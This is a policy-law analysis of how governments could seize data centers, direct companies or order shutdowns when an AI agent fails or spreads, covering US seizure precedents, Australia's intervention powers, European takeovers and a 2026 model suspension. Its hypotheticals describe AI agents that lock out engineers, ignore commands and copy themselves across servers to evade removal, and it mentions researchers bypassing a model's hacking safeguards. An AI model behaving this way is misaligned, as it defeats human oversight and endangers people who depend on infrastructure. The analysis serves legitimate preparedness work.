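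Officials might do better to direct an order at the company than at a building. Managers at a company with US headquarters can often instruct staff in Dublin or Singapore, or delete a customer's program there from an office in Seattle. American law already takes this approach to evidence, since the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. No equally clear law requires a provider to stop a program running in another country, and the Irish or Singaporean authorities might object if their hospitals depended on the same servers.

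Taking control of a single site could also achieve less than officials expected, because the building might hold only part of a customer's data, with the encryption keys or management software elsewhere. Closing the site could also disrupt services far away. In October 2025, a fault in automated software at Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia affected customers around the world, partly because some services elsewhere depended on that region. Amazon's engineers had to correct the fault by hand. If the government had closed the region to contain the fault, the engineers would first have had to restore those services from another location.

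National borders also limit court-approved operations. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malware called PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States, using a method that French investigators and a French security company had developed. Authorities in other countries had to arrange removals under their own laws. Investigators could tolerate that delay because they had found a command that made PlugX delete itself. An agent that was still copying itself could use the time before the slowest country acted to return to computers that other countries had already cleaned.

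## Seizure of private businesses by the US government

None of the communications laws clearly covers the servers in a data center, so a president might consider taking over the company that owns them. Presidents have seized railroads, coal mines, telephone networks and a mail-order retailer, mostly in wartime and often to end labor disputes. Several of the laws they used have expired, and a 1952 Supreme Court decision makes it hard for a president to seize a business without a law that authorizes it.

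### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike after months of failed negotiations. Hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman relied on his general powers as President and commander in chief, and cited no specific statute. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

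On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The President's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and the Court found it in neither. Two statutes let him take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and called the procedure in one statute "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to stop strikes. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

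Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. As Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* explains, he sorted presidential acts into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power may depend on the emergency. His power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

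### A data center seized without a statute

Suppose the President orders the Commerce Department to take over the cloud company's failed data center and cites only the emergency as his authority. His lawyers would argue that the order falls in the zone of twilight, because the 1947 vote concerned strikes and Congress has never decided whether a president may seize a data center to stop an AI agent.

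The company would reply that Congress has always attached conditions to seizure powers. Justice Frankfurter counted at least 16 statutes between 1916 and 1952 that let the government seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities, all with limits. Congress also let the Defense Production Act's requisition title lapse in 1953. On this view, a president who seizes a data center without meeting the conditions of any existing law is defying Congress, and his power is at its weakest.

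The company has the better argument if the data center has simply stopped working, but the government's position would be stronger if an AI agent inside were doing serious, continuing damage. Justice Tom Clark, one of the six who voted against Truman, thought a president has extensive powers in a grave emergency when Congress has not prescribed a procedure. Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize property "only for a short, explicitly temporary period" that would end automatically unless Congress approved. A careful president might therefore write a ten-day limit into the order and ask Congress the same day for a law authorizing the seizure.

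Even an unlawful seizure could last long enough for engineers to erase and rebuild a data center. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days because an appeals court suspended the trial judge's injunction on the day he issued it. But the steel companies cooperated while they sued. If a cloud company withheld its passwords during the lawsuit, seizing its data centers would be much less useful.

### The seizure laws still in force

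Separate laws cover the seizure of hydroelectric projects, communications facilities and ships. For other businesses, the main peacetime law is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the draft. It allows seizure only after a company has failed to fill a government order.

The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* lets the President order goods from any company able to produce them if he decides that national security requires their prompt delivery. The goods must be "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the order is worth more than $25 million, he must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of congressional session. The company must put the order ahead of its other work. If it "refuses or fails" to do so, or to deliver the right goods on time, the President may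 take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency operate it. Anyone who willfully disobeys commits a felony and faces up to three years in prison.

The words "or fails" cover a company that is willing to deliver but can't. If a factory makes radios for the Army and its AI-controlled production line breaks down, the missed delivery could justify a seizure, but the seizure would not repair the line.

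Section 18 is a poor fit for cloud computing because it covers products, and a company that rents out servers sells a service. It does not cover orders for hospitals or other civilian users, and it probably does not cover an airline's flights. Whether it covers electricity is less certain, since some laws treat electricity as a product and others do not. The section lets the government run a plant only to produce goods the government needs, so it would not support taking over a data center to switch it off.

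A judge might read these words closely, as one did in a dispute from the Second World War. A wartime law allowed the President to seize plants equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of useful articles. Judge Sullivan (1945), in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, held that this did not cover a retailer, because distributing goods is not producing them. A divided appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court vacated its judgment after the government returned the property, so neither ruling settles the question. Section 18 is a little broader because it covers a plant "producing or furnishing" the articles, but a court would still have to accept that the results of a computation are articles.

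Two wartime laws go further in some respects. When the country is at war or war is imminent, section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, lets the President order necessary products from manufacturers and seize plants whose owners refuse. Section 2644 of the same title lets him take control of "any system of transportation" in time of war, even if no one has refused an order. It descends from the 1916 law that President Wilson used to take the railroads, and it could plausibly cover the airline in the earlier example.

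Section 18 could matter more if the Defense Production Act lapsed again. In January 1991, during an earlier lapse, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under section 18.

### What the government must pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If it takes a business temporarily, it normally owes a fair rent, which section 18 calls "rental". The government must pay even if it leaves the managers in place. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine during a wartime labor dispute even though the company's own officials kept running it, and that it had to cover losses from a wage increase it had imposed. The Court had held in an earlier case, about a laundry the Army used for several years, that compensation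 should also reflect any loss in the value of the company's customer base.

A failed data center would be difficult to value. Suppose a healthy one would rent for $5 million a month, and the government holds the failed one for three months. The company might ask for $15 million. But if repairs took the first month and cost $8 million, a tenant who had to pay for them would get only two months of use, worth $10 million, and offer at most $2 million. The government would have a good case for the lower figure, because courts usually look at what a willing buyer or tenant would pay for the property in its existing condition.

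The government may owe nothing if it orders a business to close without seizing it. In 1942 it shut down gold mines so the miners would move to more urgent work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking because the government had never taken possession of the mines. Officials who only want an AI system to stop therefore have a financial reason to prefer a closure order to a seizure, if a law allows one.

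Owners have a reason to sue early. In the steel case, the Supreme Court doubted that companies could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure and noted that much of the damage would be hard to measure. A cloud company that thought the President had no authority would probably ask for an injunction at once rather than wait for compensation.

### Who ran the seized businesses

The four best-known American seizures changed who made certain decisions. They did much less to change who did the work.

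| Seizure | Who ran the business the next day | Who stayed | What the government could newly decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | The railroads' own managers, under a federal director general | Almost everyone at first | Routes, shared use of cars and track, wages and rates |
| Telephone and telegraph companies, 1918–19 | The companies' own managers, under the Postmaster General | Almost everyone | Mergers, connections between rival networks, and rates |
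| Montgomery Ward's Chicago operations, April 1944 | Commerce Department officials, while the ousted chief executive managed much of the company by telephone | Most of the staff | Whether to follow the labor board's orders |
| Steel mills, 1952 | The company presidents, as "operating managers for the United States" | Almost everyone | Wages and working conditions, which it had not changed when it lost in court |

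By late 1917, war freight had clogged the rail lines to the Atlantic ports. The railroads were competitors, and none could redirect the others' traffic. President Wilson took control of them on 28 December and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. McAdoo could send freight by the quickest route no matter who owned the track. He also raised wages and increased rates by 28 percent. In 1918 he removed the railroads' presidents from daily operations, but mostly replaced them with other experienced railroad managers. The congestion eased that year, partly because the weather improved. This is the best evidence that a seizure can make infrastructure work better. It worked because no one had previously had the authority to coordinate the railroads.

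The Post Office took over the telephone and telegraph companies at the end of July 1918, but it had nobody who could run a telephone network. In his second bulletin, Postmaster General Albert Burleson told the companies to carry on as usual and their employees to report to the same officers as before. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, became his trusted adviser, and by the end of the year Burleson had handed operations to a board of industry executives. He used his authority to approve 34 mergers between competing telephone systems and to make the telegraph companies operate as one. Burleson (1918) urged Congress in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* to extend government control and buy the networks, but Congress did not, and the companies got them back in the summer of 1919.

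Sewell Avery, chief executive of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to renew a union contract or obey the National War Labor Board. President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago operations in April 1944, and two soldiers carried Avery out when he would not leave his office. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, point out that the seizure achieved little, since Avery could still run most of the company by telephone. The government gave the company back in less than two weeks. That December, after another strike, it seized Montgomery Ward facilities in nine cities. Time's *The Army's Here Again* reported that union members in Detroit ended a 19-day picket when the Army arrived.

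John Blackman identified 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes, beginning with Lincoln's seizure of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad in 1864. Ragan (1968) reports this count in a review, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes by John L. Blackmun*, whose title misspells Blackman's name. Most of the seizures took place in wartime. According to the Independent Institute, Truman seized 28 industrial properties between April 1945 and August 1946, some of them whole industries.

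Many of the seizure orders expressly kept the existing managers at work. When strikes threatened eight companies around Toledo, Ohio, *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) directed the Secretary of War to let management continue "to the maximum degree possible". The Army had to return each plant within 60 days of deciding that the plant was as productive as before the dispute.

### When the government replaced the managers

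A few seizures went further. In October 1941 the Army took over Air Associates, a small aircraft-parts company whose managers refused to deal with a newly elected union. According to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official history, the Army took direct charge of operations and pressed the board of directors to replace the management. Production soon returned to normal, and the company signed a union contract in December. But within three months of getting its plant back, the company had fallen behind again, and it improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. A shortage of money may explain part of this, but the episode still suggests that the old managers knew things about production that their replacements did not.

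The case of Brewster Aeronautical, a Navy aircraft maker, is closer to a technical failure, because the company's main problems were poor management and late, badly built planes. The Navy seized it in April 1942, installed a new president and returned it about a month later. The trouble continued under several more changes of leadership, and the Navy canceled its main contract in 1944. New owners or managers can eventually fix a badly run factory, but seizing Brewster did not let the Navy do so quickly.

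The Navy had more success with radio in 1917. When the United States entered the First World War, the Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations into its own network and closed the rest. It could do this because it already ran radio stations and trained its own operators, so it did not depend on the companies' managers the way the Post Office later did.

### Why seizure does less when the software is at fault

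Most of the seized plants were in working order, and their staff knew how to run them. Production had stopped, or was about to, because an employer and a union could not agree. Once the government could set the terms, or at least promise to settle them, people had a reason to go back to work. For example, the Army seized North American Aviation in June 1941 to end a strike, and the workers returned and production resumed.

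The owner and engineers of the cloud company's data center already want the servers to work. If the government seizes the data center and follows its usual practice of keeping the staff, the same engineers will report to a federal official, and the AI agent will still ignore their commands. The seizure might slow the engineers down if they have to explain each step to people who do not know the system. Some might resign, which the seizure laws would not prevent.

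Seizure would be more useful if the owner were the obstacle. Suppose the utility's AI system is making dangerous errors, but the company keeps it running because switching to manual control would cost $3 million a day. Officials who took over the utility could order the switch, and the government would probably have to pay for it. This would work as long as the engineers could still run the grid by hand. Seizure could also make several companies act together, as with the railroads. If an AI agent were spreading among cloud companies, each might hesitate to disconnect from the others for fear of losing customers, but a single person in charge of all of them could make them disconnect at the same time.

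Today some of the people who understand a utility's systems may work for another company. Roosevelt's Toledo order let the Army exercise the seized companies' contractual rights, and a similar order would let officials demand help from the firm that supplied the utility's AI system. But it would not put that firm's engineers under their control. If the software ran on the supplier's own servers, the supplier would still control those servers after the government took the utility's control room.

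The government could also bring in a new operator, such as a rival cloud company. Its engineers would know how to run a large data center, but they would need time to learn this one and a way to bypass the agent. To operate without any private company, as the Navy did with radio, the government would have to employ people who already ran similar systems.

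## Foreign laws on requisition, takeover and government intervention

The US Navy could run commercial radio stations in 1917 because it already employed radio operators. Similarly, Australia's government can, as a last resort, send specialists from an intelligence agency to work on a private company's computer systems, even if the company objects. Most other countries' laws are closer to the American ones, which change who owns or directs a business but usually leave its staff to do the work.

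### Australia's three steps

The Australian powers are in Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*. Parliament added them through the *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*. The 2018 Act covers eleven sectors, including energy, transport, and data storage or processing, and gives special status to "critical infrastructure assets" within them, such as an electricity network that serves at least 100,000 customers or the systems an airline uses to provide its flights. The Act could reach the utility, airline and cloud company in the earlier example if they were Australian, although the data center would count as critical only if it mainly served governments or other critical businesses.

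Part 3A has three steps, each more intrusive than the last. The Minister for Home Affairs authorizes each step, and the Secretary, who heads the department, carries it out.

| | Information-gathering direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary does | Orders a company to hand over information | Orders a company to do something specific, or to stop doing it | Asks the Australian Signals Directorate to act on the company's systems |
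| Type of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | A cyber security incident only |
| Extra tests | The direction is proportionate and technically feasible | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | The same tests as for an action direction, and an action direction would not be a practical and effective response |
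| Who must agree | The Minister | The Minister | The Minister, the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister |
| Penalty for disobeying | A civil penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | A civil penalty for refusing to help, and police may force entry |

Before authorizing any of the three, the Minister must be satisfied that an incident has affected a critical asset or is likely to, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security. The Minister must also be satisfied that no existing federal or state regulatory system could provide "a practical and effective response". If the government has declared a national emergency that covers the incident, the Minister can skip the test of serious harm but must still find that existing regulatory systems are inadequate.

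The process can be fast. The Minister normally has to give the company 24 hours to comment on a draft action direction or intervention request, but can skip this if the delay would make the measure ineffective. In an urgent case, the Secretary can apply, the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister can agree, and the Minister can approve, all by telephone, but they must put everything in writing within 48 hours. An authorization lasts up to 20 days. The Minister can issue another when it expires, but must consider how many there have already been.

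### What the Signals Directorate may do to a company's computers

The Australian Signals Directorate collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps defend Australian networks. Under an intervention request, its staff may:

- access, modify and analyze the company's computers, and install software for the analysis
- copy, change, restore or delete data and programs
- change how a computer functions
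- disconnect computers from a network, or connect new ones
- take computers away from the building

These powers cover most of what engineers would need to do to remove an AI agent from a data center. The engineers could isolate the servers, copy the agent to study it, delete it and restore clean software from a backup. The FBI's 2021 warrant for the Microsoft Exchange servers was much narrower.

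The request must match the wording that the Minister approved. If the agent moved to a type of system that the request did not mention, the staff might need new approval to follow it. The staff may not intercept communications on a telecommunications network, which could stop them from monitoring messages between copies of the agent. They also may not attack the person responsible for the incident. When the request ends, they must return any computers they took and disconnect any they added.

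Directorate staff can require the company to let them onto its premises and to give them any information or assistance they reasonably need. They can require the same of a "managed service provider", a firm that manages any part of an asset or its operation. A firm that supplied the utility's AI system and kept it running would probably qualify. American seizure laws give the government no such power over a supplier.

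If the company refuses entry, Directorate staff may enter anyway, and police may help them by using reasonable force against property, such as breaking the lock on a server room. But the intervention powers do not authorize force against people. If the only engineer who knew a password refused to reveal it, the company could face a penalty and the engineer might be committing the separate crime of obstructing an official, but nobody could use these powers to get the password from her by force.

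The Directorate's staff might not know what to do. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warns that officials who do not know a cloud provider's systems could mismanage a recovery and make an outage longer and wider than if the provider had handled it. It suggests that governments and providers agree in advance on what kind of disaster would justify a takeover, and practice for one together.

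The Australian Act already provides for some of this preparation. The government can privately designate the most important assets as "systems of national significance" and then require their operators to write response plans, hold cyber security exercises and undergo checks for weaknesses. It can also require them to install software that sends technical information about the system to the Directorate. Directorate staff who had watched a utility's network for a year would be much more useful if its AI system failed, though they would still know less about the network than the utility's own engineers.

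### An AI malfunction without an attacker

Until December 2024, all three steps required a cyber security incident. The Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) removed that condition from the first two and kept it for intervention. It also extended the scheme to data storage systems that hold information critical to an asset, and let a single direction cover several companies. The main Act doesn't define "serious incident", but the law firm Lander & Rogers explains in *Strengthening critical infrastructure legislation* that the term is meant to have its ordinary meaning.

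If an AI system blacked out a large city by mistake, that would be a serious incident in any ordinary sense, so the government could use an information-gathering direction. It could ask the utility which substations the system controlled and the supplier what had changed in the latest update. A company only has to answer as far as it can, so a supplier that did not understand its own model's behavior could say so without breaking the law.

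The government could also use an action direction, which fits some AI failures well. The Minister must find that the company is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps, and a utility whose AI system had locked out its engineers would meet that test. The Secretary could order the utility to disconnect the system and run the grid by hand, which American law might not clearly allow after an accidental failure. If a utility kept a dangerous AI system running to save money, the government could also use an action direction instead of seizing the company.

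The direction must be technically feasible, however, and a company that takes all reasonable steps to comply commits no offense. The Secretary could order the utility to disconnect a controller, but ordering it to regain control of the grid by a set date would be useless if nobody knew how.

Intervention is harder to justify. The Parliament of Australia defined a cyber security incident as one that involves unauthorized access or changes to data or programs, or unauthorized interference with how computers work or communicate. Access or interference "by a person" is unauthorized if that person was not entitled to cause it. Australian law treats companies as persons, but not computer programs.

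If the utility's AI system simply stops, or forecasts demand badly, there is no cyber security incident, because the utility was entitled to run the system on its own computers and nobody else has interfered with them. The same is probably true if the system changes the passwords and locks the engineers out. This looks like a hack, but the only person who could have caused it is the utility, which was entitled to change its own passwords. The government might argue that the AI supplier caused the lockout without permission. The Act supports this argument a little, because it gives the example of an employee or agent who exceeds their authority, but "agent" there means a person or firm that acts for the company, not an AI agent.

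The definition fits much better once an AI agent spreads beyond its operator's machines. If the cloud company's agent breaks into a hospital's servers, the company has caused access that it was not entitled to cause. The definition does not require the company to have intended this, whereas section 215A of the US Federal Power Act normally requires a malicious act. The Directorate's powers would probably not cover an agent that stayed on its operator's machines, but they would probably cover one that spread to other companies' machines.

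The Minister only has to be satisfied that there is a cyber security incident, whether or not anyone can identify the person responsible. A minister who had good reason to suspect an intruder in the first hours could therefore authorize an intervention, but would have to revoke it if it proved unnecessary.

The government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre says in *Government assistance* that companies can always ask for advice or for help with a serious incident. The gap in the definition would therefore matter mainly if the operator refused help.

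Australia would have as much trouble as the United States in dealing with copies of an agent abroad, because an asset outside Australia is not a critical infrastructure asset. But an action direction could arguably require a cloud company to delete a program from its foreign servers if that program was damaging an Australian asset.

### Oversight, use and the 2026 proposals

Australia does not appear to have used the intervention power so far. The Minister must give Parliament yearly statistics on how often the government uses Part 3A, and the Secretary must report each incident to a parliamentary committee on intelligence. The existence of a ministerial authorization can be secret under the Act, so the public might learn of a secret intervention only as a number in the yearly statistics. The Carnegie Endowment has found no precedent anywhere for a government taking over a cloud service.

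If the power is ever used, the Directorate must report within three months on what it did and how well it worked. An independent inspector-general also oversees its actions. Courts have a smaller role. Lander & Rogers point out that companies cannot challenge Part 3A decisions under the main statute for reviewing government decisions. Companies could still challenge a decision in the High Court, which has constitutional power to review ministers' actions, but only on the ground that the decision was unlawful.

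Section 32 of the Act separately lets the Minister order a company to do something, or stop doing it, when security is threatened. This power is slow to use because the Minister must first have an adverse assessment of the company from the domestic intelligence service, negotiate in good faith, establish that no other regulatory system would work, and normally allow 28 days for comments. "Security" here means protection from threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, so an innocent malfunction would rarely qualify.

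On 25 March 2026, the government opened a consultation on changing section 32, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* (2026). The law firm Ashurst reports that the government thinks two of the section's conditions, the adverse assessment and the rule about other regulatory systems, have hindered it in practice. The Department of Home Affairs' *Public consultation paper SOCI Act ministerial directions reforms* is mostly about hostile states that could reach Australian infrastructure through suppliers' software updates and remote maintenance. A faster section 32 process could make it easier to remove a risky supplier before anything went wrong, but it would not extend the Directorate's power to intervene after an accident.

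### Gazprom Germania, 2022

Three recent European takeovers show what a government gains by taking control of a company but leaving its staff to run the machines.

Gazprom Germania was the German subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company. It sold gas to German utilities and factories and controlled gas storage sites, including the country's largest, at Rehden. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom suddenly gave up the subsidiary, which passed to an obscure Russian owner that ordered its liquidation.

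On 4 April the German economy ministry made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, the company's trustee. The agency received the owner's voting rights and the power to hire, dismiss and instruct managers. It put an experienced energy executive in charge, and the company's traders and engineers stayed at work.

The trusteeship stopped the liquidation and kept the company's contracts with its German customers in force. It also let the government refill Rehden, which Gazprom had left almost empty. By November, Rehden was mostly full. But the trusteeship did not secure the company's gas supply. In May, Russia imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania, and its supplies from Russia stopped. The company had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices, with state loans that eventually reached about €13.8 billion. In November 2022 the government nationalized it under a new name,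 Securing Energy for Europe.

Germany controlled the company but not its main supplier, which was foreign and hostile. It could still buy gas elsewhere, because Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas. A government that took over a utility whose AI system ran on a foreign company's servers could not replace the software nearly as easily.

### British Steel, 2025

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe had the last two blast furnaces in Britain still making steel from iron ore. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, said that the works were losing about £700,000 a day and that it was considering closing them. In April the government came to believe Jingye was no longer buying enough raw materials to keep the furnaces going. A blast furnace that cools down without careful preparation can be damaged beyond repair, so ministers had days to act.

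Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday 12 April. The Act lets a minister order a steel company to keep using particular equipment. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can take control of that equipment and do anything with it that the company could have done. Officials can enter the site by force. An executive who disobeys an order without a good reason faces up to two years in prison.

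The government found and paid for coking coal and iron ore for the works, and sent officials to the site. A long-serving British Steel manager became interim chief executive, and both furnaces stayed lit.

The steelworks was unprofitable, and Jingye still owned the company at the end of 2025, while talks about its future continued. By then the government had spent more than £200 million on raw materials, wages and other running costs, and had no agreed way to end the arrangement.

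The case is good evidence that a government can keep a plant running against its owner's wishes when the equipment works and the staff want to continue. Steelworkers had turned Jingye executives away from the site on the morning of the vote. The case also suggests that a missing legal power may be a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a parliament can create the power in a day if enough members agree.

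### Nexperia, 2025–26

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order against the company under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributed the order to serious governance failures that threatened to take important technology out of Europe.

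The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while production continued as usual, but it did not put the state in charge of the factories. For a year, Nexperia could not move operations, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without the ministry's approval, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025).

The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, went further. It suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and moved all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the court acted independently of the minister. The court explained in Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber* that Wingtech's holding company still owned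 the shares but had temporarily lost most of its votes. Nexperia's chief financial officer became acting chief executive, so the company's own people were again running it day to day.

The Dutch authorities now had firm legal control of the parent company, but most of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to a factory in Dongguan, China, for packaging and testing. China soon restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, as Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) describes. The Chinese subsidiary then reportedly told its employees to follow its own managers and ignore instructions from head office. In late October, head office stopped sending silicon wafers to the subsidiary. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America.

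The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force. Nexperia welcomed the decision in its *Update on company developments* (2025) but said a full recovery would need more cooperation from its own Chinese companies. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into the company's management. The investigation covers the former leadership and Wingtech's conduct since October 2025, and the court expected it to take several months, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

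The Netherlands probably stopped the company's European technology and equipment from leaving, which was the purpose of the order, but it could not make the Dongguan factory obey. The factory had its own managers and staff, working machines and the support of another government, and no Dutch court could send anyone in to replace its managers and staff. A cloud company with data centers in several countries could split in the same way. If a government took over its headquarters, the foreign sites might stop accepting commands, because of either their managers or an AI agent running there.

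### General requisition laws in four countries

The takeovers in Britain and the Netherlands each involved one company. Many countries also have general laws that let the state requisition almost anything in a severe enough emergency. Four of these laws differ mainly in what triggers them and in whether they can compel people as well as companies.

| Law | Trigger | Assets it reaches | Who operates them afterwards | Is computing covered? |
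|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security | Any property, through temporary emergency regulations | Whoever the regulations choose, which could be the existing staff | Probably. The Act does not name it, but regulations can requisition property and protect communications systems |
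| France: Defense Code, as amended in August 2023 | A present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities, the population, territory or state institutions, or one that engages France's defense commitments | Any person, goods or services | Usually the owner's staff if the state requisitions a service; the state can also use requisitioned goods itself | Yes, since cloud computing is a service |
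| China: National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | A decision to mobilize because of a threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Materials, equipment and facilities, plus control over whole industries | The authority that requisitions the asset, or the existing staff under state direction | Yes. The law lets the state control telecommunications and "information networks" |
| Ukraine: law on taking property under martial law (2012) | Martial law, or in some cases a state of emergency | Private property, including shares in companies | Managers whom the state chooses, with most of the existing staff | Probably, as property. Martial law also allows controls on computer networks |

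The British and French laws could apply to an AI accident because neither requires an attacker. The British Act expressly counts the loss of energy, communications or transport as a threat to human welfare, so a blackout caused by a software error could qualify as easily as one caused by a storm. The government must show that existing laws are not enough. The government's regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. No government has used this part of the Act, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers preferred to ask Parliament for a new law.

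The French reform replaced older rules that dealt mainly with military needs. The cabinet can now requisition whatever it needs to meet a threat, and the prime minister can act alone in urgent cases affecting national defense. The measures must be proportionate, and the state must compensate owners for their direct losses. If the cloud provider for an air base in France failed, the base could get computing from another provider through a requisition, much as an American base could through a rated order.

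China's mobilization law fits an AI accident less well because it requires a threat to the nation's sovereignty or security. Officials would more likely use the Emergency Response Law, which lets them requisition property to deal with accidents and disasters. They might not need either law for the grid, since the state already owns the companies that run it.

Ukraine has the most recent wartime experience. In November 2022 the government took over the shares of five strategic companies that made aircraft engines, transformers and trucks, and produced and refined oil. The Defense Ministry held the shares, and the state put new managers in charge of the two oil companies, which gave it control over where their output went. But the takeover could not repair the main refinery of one of them, Ukrtatnafta, which Russian missiles had knocked out seven months earlier.

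Three of the four laws, or related laws, can also require people to work. France can requisition a person. China can call on most adult men up to age 60 and most adult women up to 55 to support national defense, which includes keeping transport and communications running. Ukraine can impose compulsory labor under martial law. Regulations under the British Act cannot impose compulsory military service or ban strikes, but it is less clear whether they could order a civilian engineer to report for work.

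France's power to summon individuals gives it an advantage over the Defense Production Act and the American seizure laws, none of which can make a particular engineer help. If only 20 people in France knew how to restart a utility's network by hand, the government could summon all of them, even if half had retired or moved to other companies. However, it could not summon a foreign supplier's engineers who lived in California, and it would gain little from an engineer who came unwillingly and withheld what she knew.

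## Powers to order an AI system shut down

Officials may be able to find an engineer who can switch off a failing AI system even if they cannot find one who can repair it. A shutdown order is a closure order for software that requires a company to stop running an AI system or to stop customers from using it. If the utility in the earlier example obeys such an order, its AI system will stop switching lines unpredictably, but the order will not give anyone working control of the grid. Engineers will still have to run it by hand, if they can.

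A shutdown order is most useful against an AI agent that is spreading, because each copy that stops is one fewer to track down. It does not help when a scheduling system has already crashed.

The effects also depend on who receives the order. Many companies use AI models by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers, so the developer can stop a model for all its customers at once. Suppose 40 utilities use the same model and it is failing at one of them. If the government orders that utility to stop using the model, only one grid switches to fallback operation, but if it orders the developer to shut the model down, all 40 switch at about the same time.

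### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to stop access to an AI model. Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work.

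Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main demand, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic obtain a license before transferring either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", wherever located. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

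The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same. The company has an obvious interest in that account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

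On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

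### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation (15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)), lets the department tell a company that it needs a license for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert said the department had never used the first power before.

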